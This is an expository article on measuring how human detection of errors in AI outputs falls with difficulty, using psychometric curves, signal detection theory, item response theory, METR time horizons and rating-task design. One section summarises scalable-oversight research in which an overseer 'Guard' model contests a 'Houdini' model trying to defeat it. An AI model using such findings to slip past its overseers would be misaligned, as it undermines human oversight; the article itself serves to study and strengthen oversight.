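# Measuring how human error detection falls with difficulty: psychometric functions and signal detection theory

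## Detection curves and signal detection theory: the basic ideas

Psychophysics is the part of experimental psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what reaches their senses, such as how bright a flash must be before someone reports it. Two of its tools also apply when people check the outputs of AI models for errors, which they miss more often as the material gets harder. The psychometric function, or detection curve, plots the chance of noticing an error against the difficulty of the material. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell flawed material from sound material and how willing they are to call something flawed.

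Suppose a rater, meaning a person who judges whether a model's output contains an error, checks a model's solutions to maths problems at three increasing levels of difficulty. She catches 95% of the errors at the first level, 70% at the second and 20% at the third. (The numbers are invented.) These three results don't establish how her detection rate changes between or beyond those levels. It may decline gradually as the problems get harder, or it may stay high until they exceed her competence and then fall sharply. The difference matters to anyone who relies on her ratings, because a sharp fall would give very little warning before the ratings became worthless, while a gradual decline would give some.

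### The detection curve

A common form of the detection curve is the four-parameter logistic function:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(β(x − α)))

Here x is the difficulty of an item, on a scale where larger numbers mean that errors are harder to detect, and P(x) is the probability that the rater flags an error of that difficulty. Choosing the units of x is a separate problem. The expression 1 / (1 + exp(β(x − α))) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that falls from 1 for very easy items to 0 for very hard ones. The parameters γ and λ rescale it to lie between a floor and a ceiling.

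The floor γ is the guess rate. When an error is far too hard for a rater to detect, a flawed solution looks the same to her as a sound one, so she flags both equally often. In a yes-or-no task, the floor is therefore the rate of false flags. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, Govindasamy, Tuten and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of curve to the responses of five people who pressed a button to report whether they had seen a tiny flash of light. Some trials contained no flash, and γ represented how often people reported one anyway. If people must instead choose between alternatives, one of which is right, the floor is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 50% with two alternatives.

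The lapse rate λ is the distance between the curve's ceiling and 100%. It covers errors that the rater misses for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as inattention or pressing the wrong key. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* defines lapses strictly, as only the misses that would remain however easy the item became. Missing the easiest item in a test doesn't prove a lapse, since that item may still be fairly hard.

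The other two parameters matter most for deciding between decline and collapse. The threshold α is the difficulty at which the curve lies halfway between its ceiling and its floor. The steepness β sets how fast the curve falls there, with the sigmoid falling at a rate of β/4 per unit of difficulty. Steepness is easier to picture as a spread, the range of difficulty over which the sigmoid falls from 75% to 25%. The sigmoid equals 75% where exp(β(x − α)) is 1/3 and 25% where that exponential is 3, so the spread is 2 ln 3 / β, or about 2.2/β.

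Threshold and spread describe the sigmoid before it is scaled to fit between the floor and ceiling. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, follow the same practice because guessing and lapsing have nothing to do with the stimulus, while the sigmoid describes the mechanism of interest. Other papers use different conventions, so published figures can mislead a reader who does not check which one applies. Govindasamy and colleagues put the threshold at 78% of the sigmoid instead of 50%. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* measures steepness by the width from the 5% point to the 95% point, which for a logistic curve is about 2.7 times the spread. Most of this literature also puts stimulus strength on the horizontal axis, so its curves rise, whereas the same curve falls when the axis shows difficulty.

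Take two raters with the same threshold, difficulty 5 on a nine-point scale, the same floor of 5% and the same ceiling of 95%. One has a steepness of 0.5 (spread 4.4 points), the other a steepness of 3 (spread 0.7 points). The formula gives these chances of catching an error:

| Difficulty | Shallow curve (β = 0.5) | Steep curve (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 95% |
| 3 | 71% | 95% |
| 4 | 61% | 91% |
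| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 39% | 9% |
| 7 | 29% | 5% |
| 9 | 16% | 5% |

At difficulty 3 the second rater looks much better than the first. By difficulty 7 she catches errors only at the floor rate, while the first still finds 29% of them. Their thresholds are equal, so a report that gave only thresholds would hide these differences.

Curves of quite different steepness fit the earlier rater's detection rates of 95%, 70% and 20%. One with a floor of 2%, a ceiling of 100%, a threshold of 2.34 and a steepness of 2.25 passes within a point of all three. Its spread is about one level, which is fairly gradual on a three-level scale. A curve with a floor of 20%, a ceiling of 95%, a threshold of 2.12 and a steepness of 6 fits just as well, and its spread is little more than a third of a level. Even steeper curves fit too, if the threshold moves slightly. The first two curves give different predictions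 at untested difficulties. Halfway between the second and third levels, the first predicts 42% and the second 27%. At a fourth level, the first predicts 4% and the second 20%.

So three hit rates are not enough to tell whether her detection declines or collapses. Testing more difficulty levels would help, but much of the ambiguity comes from not knowing the floor, which we can find by counting how often she flags solutions that contain no error.

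### Internal evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory starts from that second count. It assumes that checking a solution gives the rater some amount of internal evidence that something is wrong, and it treats that amount as a single number. A sound solution sometimes looks suspicious, because the notation is odd or a step is missing, and a flawed one sometimes looks fine. Over many solutions, the evidence from sound ones forms a bell-shaped distribution, and the evidence from flawed ones forms another, which overlaps the first but has a higher average. The rater flags every solution whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

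Four outcomes are possible. If the solution has an error, flagging the solution is a hit and passing it is a miss. If the solution has no error, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. Only two of the four rates are independent, since the hit and miss rates add up to 100%, as do the false-alarm and correct-rejection rates. H denotes the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate.

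From H and F the theory recovers two quantities that nobody can observe directly. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion measure c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages. Zero is neutral, a positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative c means readiness. The formulas are

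d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1.

To derive the formulas, we set the mean of the sound solutions at 0, the mean of the flawed ones at d′, both standard deviations at 1, and the cut-off at k. The share of sound solutions above k is F, so k = −z(F). The share of flawed solutions above k is H, so d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′, and subtracting half of d′ from k gives c. The derivation assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. In real data the widths often differ, which researchers check with an ROC curve, a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off varies.

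As a worked case, take the rater at the second level, where H is 0.70, and suppose that she flags 20% of sound solutions. Then z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ = 0.52 + 0.84, which is 1.37 before rounding, and c = −½(0.52 − 0.84) = 0.16. She separates flawed from sound solutions moderately well and is nearly neutral about flagging. The same arithmetic for all three levels, for a false-alarm rate of 20% and then for one of 2%, gives:

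| Level | Hit rate | d′ and c if F = 20% | d′ and c if F = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.49 and −0.40 | 3.70 and 0.20 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.37 and 0.16 | 2.58 and 0.76 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.00 and 0.84 | 1.21 and 1.45 |

The bottom row shows why false alarms matter. A rater who catches 20% of errors and flags 20% of sound solutions cannot tell the two apart. A rater who catches 20% of errors but flags only 2% of sound solutions can tell them apart fairly well and is mostly holding back her suspicions. She might catch many more errors if asked to report weaker suspicions.

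An overall accuracy score also hides this difference. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two imaginary people in a memory test who must say whether they have seen each face before. One correctly identifies about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other correctly identifies about 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2, although the first person's higher average suggests a better memory. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, who says "old" very readily. Wixted concludes that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of how people decide, even percent correct, which appears not to.

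The formulas fail for a rater who catches every error or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This is quite likely at the easy end of a detection curve. The usual fix is to adjust the count by half a trial, so 25 hits out of 25 become 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. Wixted adds that when many people score at the extremes, the problem is the experiment, which may be too easy or too short.

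The curve shows how performance changes with difficulty, while d′ and c separate the performance at each point into the observer's sensitivity and cut-off. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the standard way to combine them. The experimenter presents a target at, say, six strengths, mixed at random with an equal number of trials that have no target. This gives six hit rates and one shared false-alarm rate, from which the experimenter calculates six values of d′. Landy argues that the cut-off is the same for all six strengths because an observer who cannot tell which strength is coming cannot adjust it.

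In the 20% column of the table, c climbs from −0.40 to 0.84 even though the rater's cut-off stays 0.84 standard deviations above the average of the sound solutions. c rises because the midpoint it is measured from moves as the flawed solutions look more and more like the sound ones. (Landy measures his criterion from the average of the no-target trials, so his number would not change.) A rise in c along the curve therefore does not prove that the rater has become more timid. Landy's argument for a single cut-off may also not hold when the design moves from flashes of light to solutions of maths problems. A person can usually see that a maths problem is hard whether or not the solution contains an error, and she may well flag more cautiously, or more freely, for that reason. Only a separate false-alarm rate for each level of difficulty would show this.

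### From Fechner to the end of the fixed threshold

Detection curves and signal detection theory both rest on an idea of Gustav Fechner's. In the early 1800s Carl Friedrich Gauss had shown that repeated measurements of one quantity scatter around its true value in a bell-shaped distribution. Fechner proposed in 1860 that a sensation is itself a noisy measurement. Someone who holds 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will occasionally feel the lighter weight as the heavier, and the distance between the two sensations, in standard deviations, can be estimated from how often such mistakes occur. In 1927 Louis Thurstone applied the method to things that have no physical scale, such as preferences between two brands. That step matters for raters, since no instrument measures how wrong a proof is. *Rediscovering the Past* (Link, 1994) argues that Fechner's theory had meanwhile been forgotten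 and that he never received due credit for founding it. Wilson Tanner and John Swets extended the approach in 1954 to tasks with one item at a time and a yes-or-no answer. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic account.

Signal detection theory replaced an older theory in which each sense has a fixed threshold. *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* describes the classical version, in which a person cannot detect anything below the threshold or distinguish between events below it. In this theory, the threshold varies slightly from moment to moment, which makes the measured curve S-shaped rather than a vertical step. The average threshold is the stimulus that draws a "yes" half the time. Signal detection theory explains the same S-shaped curve by noise in the evidence. It also explains why people report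 real sensations on trials with no stimulus, which a hard cut-off handles badly. If sensations can occur without a stimulus, then no stimulus is too weak for one to occur, so "threshold" refers only to the midpoint of a detection curve.

Sanford and Halberda's experiment in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* (2023) bears this out. People briefly saw two groups of dots and said which had more. With 50 dots against 51, a difference far smaller than the limit earlier studies had assumed, they were right 51.3% of the time, slightly but measurably above chance. Yet when Sanford and Halberda surveyed 37 undergraduates and 100 online workers, between 72.5% and 94.4% endorsed a hard limit, depending on the question. Some specialists also still defend thresholds, notably in research on recognition memory.

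People thus seem inclined to believe in a sharp limit even where none exists. This is only a weak reason to distrust the intuition that a rater's detection must collapse when the material is beyond her ability, because the 51st dot does reach the eye, whereas an error in a proof may depend on a theorem the rater has never met, and then the solution may look entirely correct to her. Whether d′ for raters falls all the way to zero or only close to it remains an empirical question, and distinguishing 51.3% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 6,000 judgements.

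## Choosing a scale of difficulty

The value of the steepness β depends on the unit of difficulty. Statisticians usually express the fall in detection in logits. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. For a curve without guessing or lapses, the formula reduces to logit P = −β(x − α), a straight line that drops β logits per unit of difficulty. "Detection falls steeply" therefore has no definite meaning unless the unit of difficulty is given, because the same results can look gradual or steep depending on the scale.

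### One set of results on two axes

Suppose a rater looks for errors in solutions to problems of seven lengths, where the length of a problem is the time a skilled person takes to solve it. Her results, again invented, are these:

| Minutes to solve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

On a linear axis from 0 to 64 minutes, the curve drops steeply at the left. It falls 68 percentage points by minute 16 and only 22 more over the remaining 48 minutes, so a reader would probably say that her detection collapses at around ten minutes. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of time the same width, the seven points are evenly spaced and form a symmetrical S that falls across the whole width of the plot, and the same reader would call the decline gradual.

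On the logarithmic axis, the steepness is one logit per doubling and the spread is 2.2 doublings. On an axis in minutes, the spread is about 13 minutes, from 3.7 to 17.1, and the steepness changes along the curve, with the logit falling 64 times as fast per minute at minute 1 as at minute 64.

A steep curve can become a gradual one in the same way. On the nine-point scale, the rater whose curve had β = 3 caught 91% of errors at difficulty 4 and 9% at difficulty 6. But a nine-point scale only ranks problems unless somebody has shown that its steps are equal. If each point stood for an eightfold increase in solving time, which is three doublings, her steepness would be one logit per doubling, as in the table above, and the drop between 4 and 6 would cover a 64-fold range of solving times.

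A monotone rescaling stretches and squeezes the difficulty axis but keeps the items in order, and it can turn any smooth falling curve into any other with the same floor and ceiling. Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one rater catches more errors than another on a given problem, she does so on every scale. If her curve falls twice as fast as the other's at that problem, that also holds on every scale, because rescaling stretches both curves equally there. A true vertical break would remain under any continuous rescaling. But a test has finitely many problems, and when detection drops between two neighbouring ones, the data can't show how far apart in difficulty they are.

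So the unit has to come from outside the curve, and there should be a reason for choosing it.

### Candidate scales

The nearest equivalent to the brightness of a flash is the size of the error. An experimenter who plants errors in sound solutions can set this size, for instance by making a final figure wrong by 50%, 10% or 1%. The difficulty is then fixed before any rater sees the item, and the experimenter can make as many levels as the curve needs. Error size is an example of what Spitzer and Holstein (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, call objective difficulty, which can be counted on the item itself, as its number of features can. They distinguish it from perceived difficulty, which differs between people and AI models. However, errors of different kinds have no common size. A missing hypothesis in a proof can't be expressed as a percentage, and a proof that rests on a false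 lemma may read more smoothly than a sum with one wrong digit. Error size therefore suits a test with one type of error but doesn't extend well to the range of mistakes models make.

Another candidate is the share of people who fail the underlying task. Zhou and colleagues used a human-difficulty scale in their work on people checking model outputs. Such a scale applies to any subject, and it measures roughly what the collapse hypothesis is about, which is whether the material exceeds ordinary human competence. However, it can't separate the hardest problems, because every problem that nobody in the sample solves scores 100%. Equal steps in the percentage are also unequal in logits. Going from 50% to 60% failure is a step of 0.4 logits, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.5. Solving also differs from checking, since someone who could never factorise a large number can still multiply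 the proposed factors and see that they are wrong.

One way to measure difficulty is the time a skilled person needs, which has a unit everyone understands and no upper limit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research non-profit METR timed professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and found that the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in the average success of AI models.

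Kwa and colleagues also show how much the scale depends on who is being timed. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the ratio were constant, it would shift every task by the same distance on a logarithmic axis and leave the slope unchanged. But it was 5.5 for one issue and 18.6 for another, a difference of 1.8 doublings, so changing the reference person changes the distances between tasks, and the slope with them. The scale also has smaller problems at both ends. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. On long tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues timed only the successes, so the times may understate how hard those tasks are.

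Difficulty for raters can also be measured by either the time it takes to do a task or the time it takes to check it. Contractors needed more than an hour to do each of these issues but scored a model's attempt in 8 minutes on average, and maintainers scored one in 3.5. Checking time may not grow in proportion to working time, so the same rater's psychometric function could be steeper on one scale than on the other.

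The last candidate is the gap in ability between the rater and the model whose work she checks. This gap is the main concern when people ask what happens as models become more capable than their overseers. Measuring it requires a common scale of ability for both, which is hard to find.

### When difficulty is defined by the misses

Defining an item's difficulty as the share of raters who miss its error makes the curve uninformative if the same raters also supply the detection rates. The detection rate is one minus the share of misses, so the curve is a straight line from 100% down to 0% for any raters and any errors.

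Random variation makes this worse. Suppose ten raters check 100 equally difficult flawed solutions, and each rater has a 50% chance of catching each error. By luck alone, eight or more raters will miss the error in about five of the solutions, and two or fewer will miss it in about five others. If the solutions are then sorted by number of misses, detection appears to fall from 80% or more on the easiest to 20% or less on the hardest. A new group of raters would catch about half the errors at both ends of this scale.

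Taking difficulty from one group of raters and detection rates from another removes the built-in line but introduces a milder distortion in the opposite direction. Some items looked hardest only because the first group happened to miss them. The second group will do better on those items, which flattens the curve. This effect can be large when there are only a few raters per item.

### Item response theory

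Item response theory, the branch of statistics that testing organisations use to score exams, deals with the problem more carefully by estimating the difficulty of items and the ability of people together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If rater j has ability θⱼ and item i has difficulty xᵢ, the probability that she catches the error is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(xᵢ − θⱼ))

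This is the detection curve with a floor of zero, no lapses, a steepness of one, and the threshold α replaced by the rater's ability. A rater's ability is the difficulty at which she catches half the errors, so raters and items are measured on the same scale. A rater with ability 2 catches 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of errors at difficulties 0 to 4. A rater with ability 3 has the same curve shifted one unit to the right, and catches 95%, 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% at the same difficulties.

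The model can separate difficulty from ability because ability cancels out. When a rater checks two flawed solutions and catches exactly one of the two errors, the odds that it was the first are exp(θ − x₁) / exp(θ − x₂) = exp(x₂ − x₁), which does not depend on θ. If 73% of such raters caught the first error, the second is one logit harder, whether the raters were novices or experts. Raters therefore need not all see the same items, provided that their sets overlap.

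All this depends on every item having the same steepness. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item its own:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(βᵢ(xᵢ − θⱼ)))

The curves of two items can then cross. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and steepness 0.5, and item B has difficulty 0.5 and steepness 2. A weak rater with ability −1 catches the error in A 38% of the time and the error in B 5% of the time. For a strong rater with ability 2, the rates are 73% for A and 95% for B. So B is harder than A for the weak rater but easier for the strong one. This seems plausible for real errors. An error that depends on one theorem may be obvious to anyone who knows the theorem and missed by everyone else, while anyone can miss a slip in a long calculation. When such items are common, no single ordering by difficulty is right for all raters.

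Item response theory alone can't settle the question of collapse, however, because its unit is a convention. The Rasch model sets the steepness to one by definition. The two-parameter model usually sets the standard deviation of ability in the group to one, so steepness is measured per standard deviation of those particular raters' ability, and the same item would get a higher steepness in a more varied group. A model fitted only to hits will also assign high ability to a rater who flags everything.

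The theory is more useful as a check on an outside scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for any external measure of difficulty. The analyst first estimates difficulties from the responses, then plots them against the measure to see whether it predicts them and whether equal steps on the measure correspond to equal steps in difficulty across the range. The second condition is the one that matters for interpreting a curve's steepness.

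### Log time: the example of METR's time horizons

The most developed use of log time comes from METR's measurements of AI models. Here the models do the tasks and nobody is looking for errors, but the arithmetic carries over to raters unchanged. Kwa and colleagues fitted

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(log t − log h)))

where t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They compare this with the two-parameter model themselves. Difficulty is log t, ability is log h, and each AI model has its own steepness, whereas in the standard version each task does.

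Two horizons are enough to calculate the slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These figures date from late 2025, and METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. The increase from 27 to 289 minutes is a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The logit falls from 1.39 to 0 over that range, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.406 logits per doubling. This is equivalent to 1.35 logits per factor of ten in time. The spread is 2.2 / 0.406, or about 5.4 doublings, so success on the fitted curve falls from 75% at 44 minutes to 25% at 31 hours.

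Other measurements give steeper curves. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human time from how well models perform, puts the frontier models' horizons at about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

| Measurement | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Logits per doubling | Spread in doublings |
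|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.41 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| Frontier models in *BRIDGE* | about 120 min | about 40 min | 0.87 | 2.5 |

The *BRIDGE* figure needs some caution because its axis is derived from model performance and may have absorbed some of the scatter that flattens the other curves. On METR's timed tasks, Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.54 and 0.69. Some later work assumes a typical ratio. For example, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses five, which fixes the slope at 0.6 for every model.

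Two horizons are weak evidence that Opus 4.5 fails much more gradually than its predecessor. *How to game the METR plot* quotes a 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the 80% horizon held at 27 minutes, the ends of that interval give slopes of 0.69 and 0.25, and 0.69 is almost the same as Sonnet's slope. This calculation is rough, since both horizons come from one fitted curve and would move together. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model with one common slope for all AIs predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 scoring measures. Long tasks are scarce too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the newer set as about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The Opus curve should reach 25% somewhere beyond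 30 hours.

The logistic curve in log time is itself an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with a stricter hypothesis, in which every extra block of reasoning time multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. For a rater, this would mean that each further minute of a solution carries the same risk of losing track of the argument. This hypothesis fixes the steepness of the curve, so the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Sonnet's figure is 25% and Opus's is 9%, so if the estimates are roughly right, at least the Opus curve is much shallower than a constant risk per minute would make it.

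Nguyen and Fithian then tested log time as a scale of difficulty. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced log time with an unknown increasing function of log time, the same for all the AIs, and estimated its shape. The estimate was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are thus almost equally hard for an AI, and going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The new model's point estimates scored better than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures, mostly because of AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two fits were nearly the same.

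A flat stretch like this could mislead someone studying raters. If errors in 30-minute problems were about as hard to spot as errors in 2-minute ones, detection would stay level across that range and then begin to drop. A reader would wrongly conclude that the rater's competence drops at half an hour, when the cause is the uneven axis. Nguyen and Fithian's result concerns how hard tasks are for AIs, so the uneven stretch for people may be somewhere else or may not exist. An outside measure of difficulty may also fail altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, where human time had little to do with whether the AIs succeeded. A study of raters can guard against both problems by fitting difficulties with item response theory and plotting them against log time before it reports a slope. It should also state whose time it used.

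### The capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured difficulty by how capable the overseer and the overseen are. They treat oversight as a contest, call the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat it the Houdini, and give each a rating on the Elo system, which chess players use. The Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

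where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and one logit is 174 points. The spread is therefore always 382 points, for any contest, because the formula fixes it. Only differences between ratings count, so adding 100 points to everyone changes nothing.

What they had to find out by experiment was how skill at a particular contest depends on general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. They link the two with a function made of three straight pieces:

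- E = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

g is general ability, E is skill at the contest, and m is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds. Below g₁, the player is too weak for differences in ability to affect its skill, as with a toddler at chess. Above g₂, more ability adds no skill, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues saw both plateaus in a toy counting game. For their other contests, they used a statistical criterion to choose between a fit with plateaus and a straight line.

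This link determines the shape of the detection curve. If an overseer's skill stays at 1,000 while the skill of the models she oversees rises from a lower plateau of 800 to an upper one of 1,400, her chance of winning falls from 76% to 9% and then stays there. The fall spans 600 points of general ability if m is 1, and 200 if m is 3. The 9% floor comes from the upper plateau, not from guessing.

On the sloping pieces of the formula, the difference in skill is a constant plus m_H·g_H − m_G·g_G, where m_G and m_H are the slopes for the Guard and the Houdini. The gap g_H − g_G is therefore a valid axis only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise a 200-point gap between two weak players gives different odds than the same gap between two strong ones, and a detection curve plotted against the gap would mix these cases.

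The slopes clearly differ in the debate experiment by Engels and colleagues. Two language models defended opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third, the judge, read the transcript and picked a winner without seeing the source text. The experiment used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed level. Engels and colleagues expected this because debaters argue against each other. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on the fourth, BoolQ, both lines were mostly flat. If the debaters' line is flat, a judge of given ability does about as well against strong debaters as against weak ones, so the gap in general ability between debater and judge adds very little to what the judge's own ability predicts.

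The paper's headline figure for debate is a 51.7% success rate at a gap of 400 points, but a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The figure also assumes the best number of nested steps, in which each trusted model vets a slightly stronger one and every step must succeed. The models in the study span only 274 points of general ability, so the result for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted lines continue.

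All of these judges were language models. A human rater has no Chatbot Arena rating, because people on that site vote on the models' answers. She could get a rating as a judge from the same debates, since the Elo formula needs only her wins and losses, but her general ability, and so the gap between her and the models, would still be unknown.

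## Designing the rating task

Once a study has a scale of difficulty, its designer must decide what to ask the raters. The question sets the floor of the detection curve and determines whether the results can distinguish raters who miss errors from raters who notice them but don't report them.

### Judging one output at a time

In the simplest design, the rater reads one output and either flags it or passes it. This is close to what people who check model outputs do at work, and each judgement requires one reading. The floor of the psychometric function is the rater's false-alarm rate, so the study has to include correct outputs to measure it. The hit and false-alarm rates together give d′ and c.

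Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that d′ shifts with the rater's criterion when the spread of the evidence differs between flawed and sound outputs. They add that a yes-or-no task can't test whether the two spreads are equal.

A rating task can. The rater also reports how sure she is, for instance from 1 (certainly sound) to 5 (certainly flawed). As Landy describes, the analyst first counts only a 5 as a flag, then a 4 or a 5, and so on, which gives four cut-offs from one set of judgements. An invented example:

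| Counted as a flag | False alarms | Hits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 10% | 49% | 1.26 |
| 4 or 5 | 20% | 63% | 1.17 |
| 3 to 5 | 40% | 79% | 1.06 |
| 2 to 5 | 60% | 89% | 0.97 |

The four values of d′ fall because the evidence from flawed outputs varies 1.25 times as much as the evidence from sound ones. With equal spreads, they would agree. Real errors might well behave like this, since some are blatant and others nearly invisible. A flag-or-pass study would have produced only one of the four values, depending on how cautious the rater was.

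The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because it uses all the cut-offs. Its floor is 50%, and in the example it is about 78%. Asking for confidence takes a few seconds per output, so there is little reason to leave it out. *Visual processing* combined each response with its confidence rating into a single eight-point scale, and used that scale to calculate a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume equal spreads.

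Neither design measures whether the rater found the actual error. If she flags a flawed proof because she distrusts a correct step, she still scores a hit.

### Choosing between two outputs

In a paired design, the rater sees a flawed output and a sound one and picks the better. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, or 1/m with m outputs to choose from. Because she has to choose one, her general reluctance to flag errors has no effect, which is why many psychophysicists prefer this design. For the same reason, it can't show how many flawed outputs she would accept if they arrived one at a time.

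Some bias can remain. Landy notes that people often favour one of the two positions, and *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) reports d′ alongside percent correct for that reason. The wording of the question matters too. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a model, and asked some of them to pick the model's answer and others to pick the person's. The two tasks are logically the same, but with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, the human judges had a d′ of 0.77 on the first and 0.27 on the second. "Which of these contains an error?" and "Which of these is right?" may therefore give different curves, so a study should use one of them throughout.

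A rater has to read two outputs to judge a pair. Judging 100 pairs would take 27 hours at the eight minutes METR's contractors took to score one attempt. However, each judgement of a pair is more informative than a single flag. For a rater whose d′ is 1, the standard error of d′ after reading 100 outputs is about 0.26 with single flags and 0.27 with pairs, so the same amount of reading gives nearly the same precision.

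### Pointing to the wrong step

In the most demanding design, the rater must identify the wrong step, which rules out most lucky hits. If exactly one of m steps is wrong and the rater must choose one, the guessing floor is 1/m, or 20% for a five-step solution and 5% for a twenty-step one. The main drawback is that somebody has to locate every error to make the answer key. An early mistake can also make later steps wrong, so the key must specify whether those count. If the error is a missing case, the rater has no step to point to.

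Longer solutions also make the wrong step harder to find. Suppose the wrong step gives the rater evidence of error that is, on average, one standard deviation higher than a sound step does. She identifies it 49% of the time among five steps and 23% among twenty. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, so her curve would fall with difficulty even if she judged each step equally well. The designer can prevent this by dividing every solution into the same number of passages.

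Asking raters for a second choice of where the error is takes little extra effort and adds information. In one experiment in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, six people had to say which of three intervals contained a faint touch. When their first choice was wrong, their second was right 536 times out of 932, against the 466 expected from guessing, so they had some evidence about the touch even when they first chose wrongly. Likewise, a rater whose second choices are better than chance has some sense of where the error is, even if her first choices alone might suggest she has none.

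### Why raw percentages mislead

An unbiased rater who judges one output at a time puts her cut-off halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each. She then judges a proportion Φ(d′/2) of the flawed outputs correctly, and the same proportion of the sound ones. Here Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, and Φ is the inverse of z.

In a paired design, the rater sees a flawed output and a sound one, and picks the one with less evidence of error. The evidence of error in the flawed output minus that in the sound one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the two are independent and each has variance 1. She is right when this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2).

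| d′ | Single output | Pair | One wrong step in 5 | One wrong step in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 49% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 79% | 56% |

In the last two columns, d′ is the distance between a wrong step and a sound step.

Suppose raters in one study flag single solutions to undergraduate problems, half of them flawed, and are right 76% of the time. Raters in another study judge pairs of solutions to research problems and are also right 76% of the time. The first result corresponds to a d′ of 1.41 and the second to a d′ of 1.00, so sensitivity is almost a third lower on the harder material even though accuracy is the same.

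Bias also distorts percent correct, as in Wixted's memory test. If half the outputs are flawed, a rater with a d′ of 1 who flags 2% of the sound ones is right 56% of the time, compared with 69% for an unbiased rater with the same d′.

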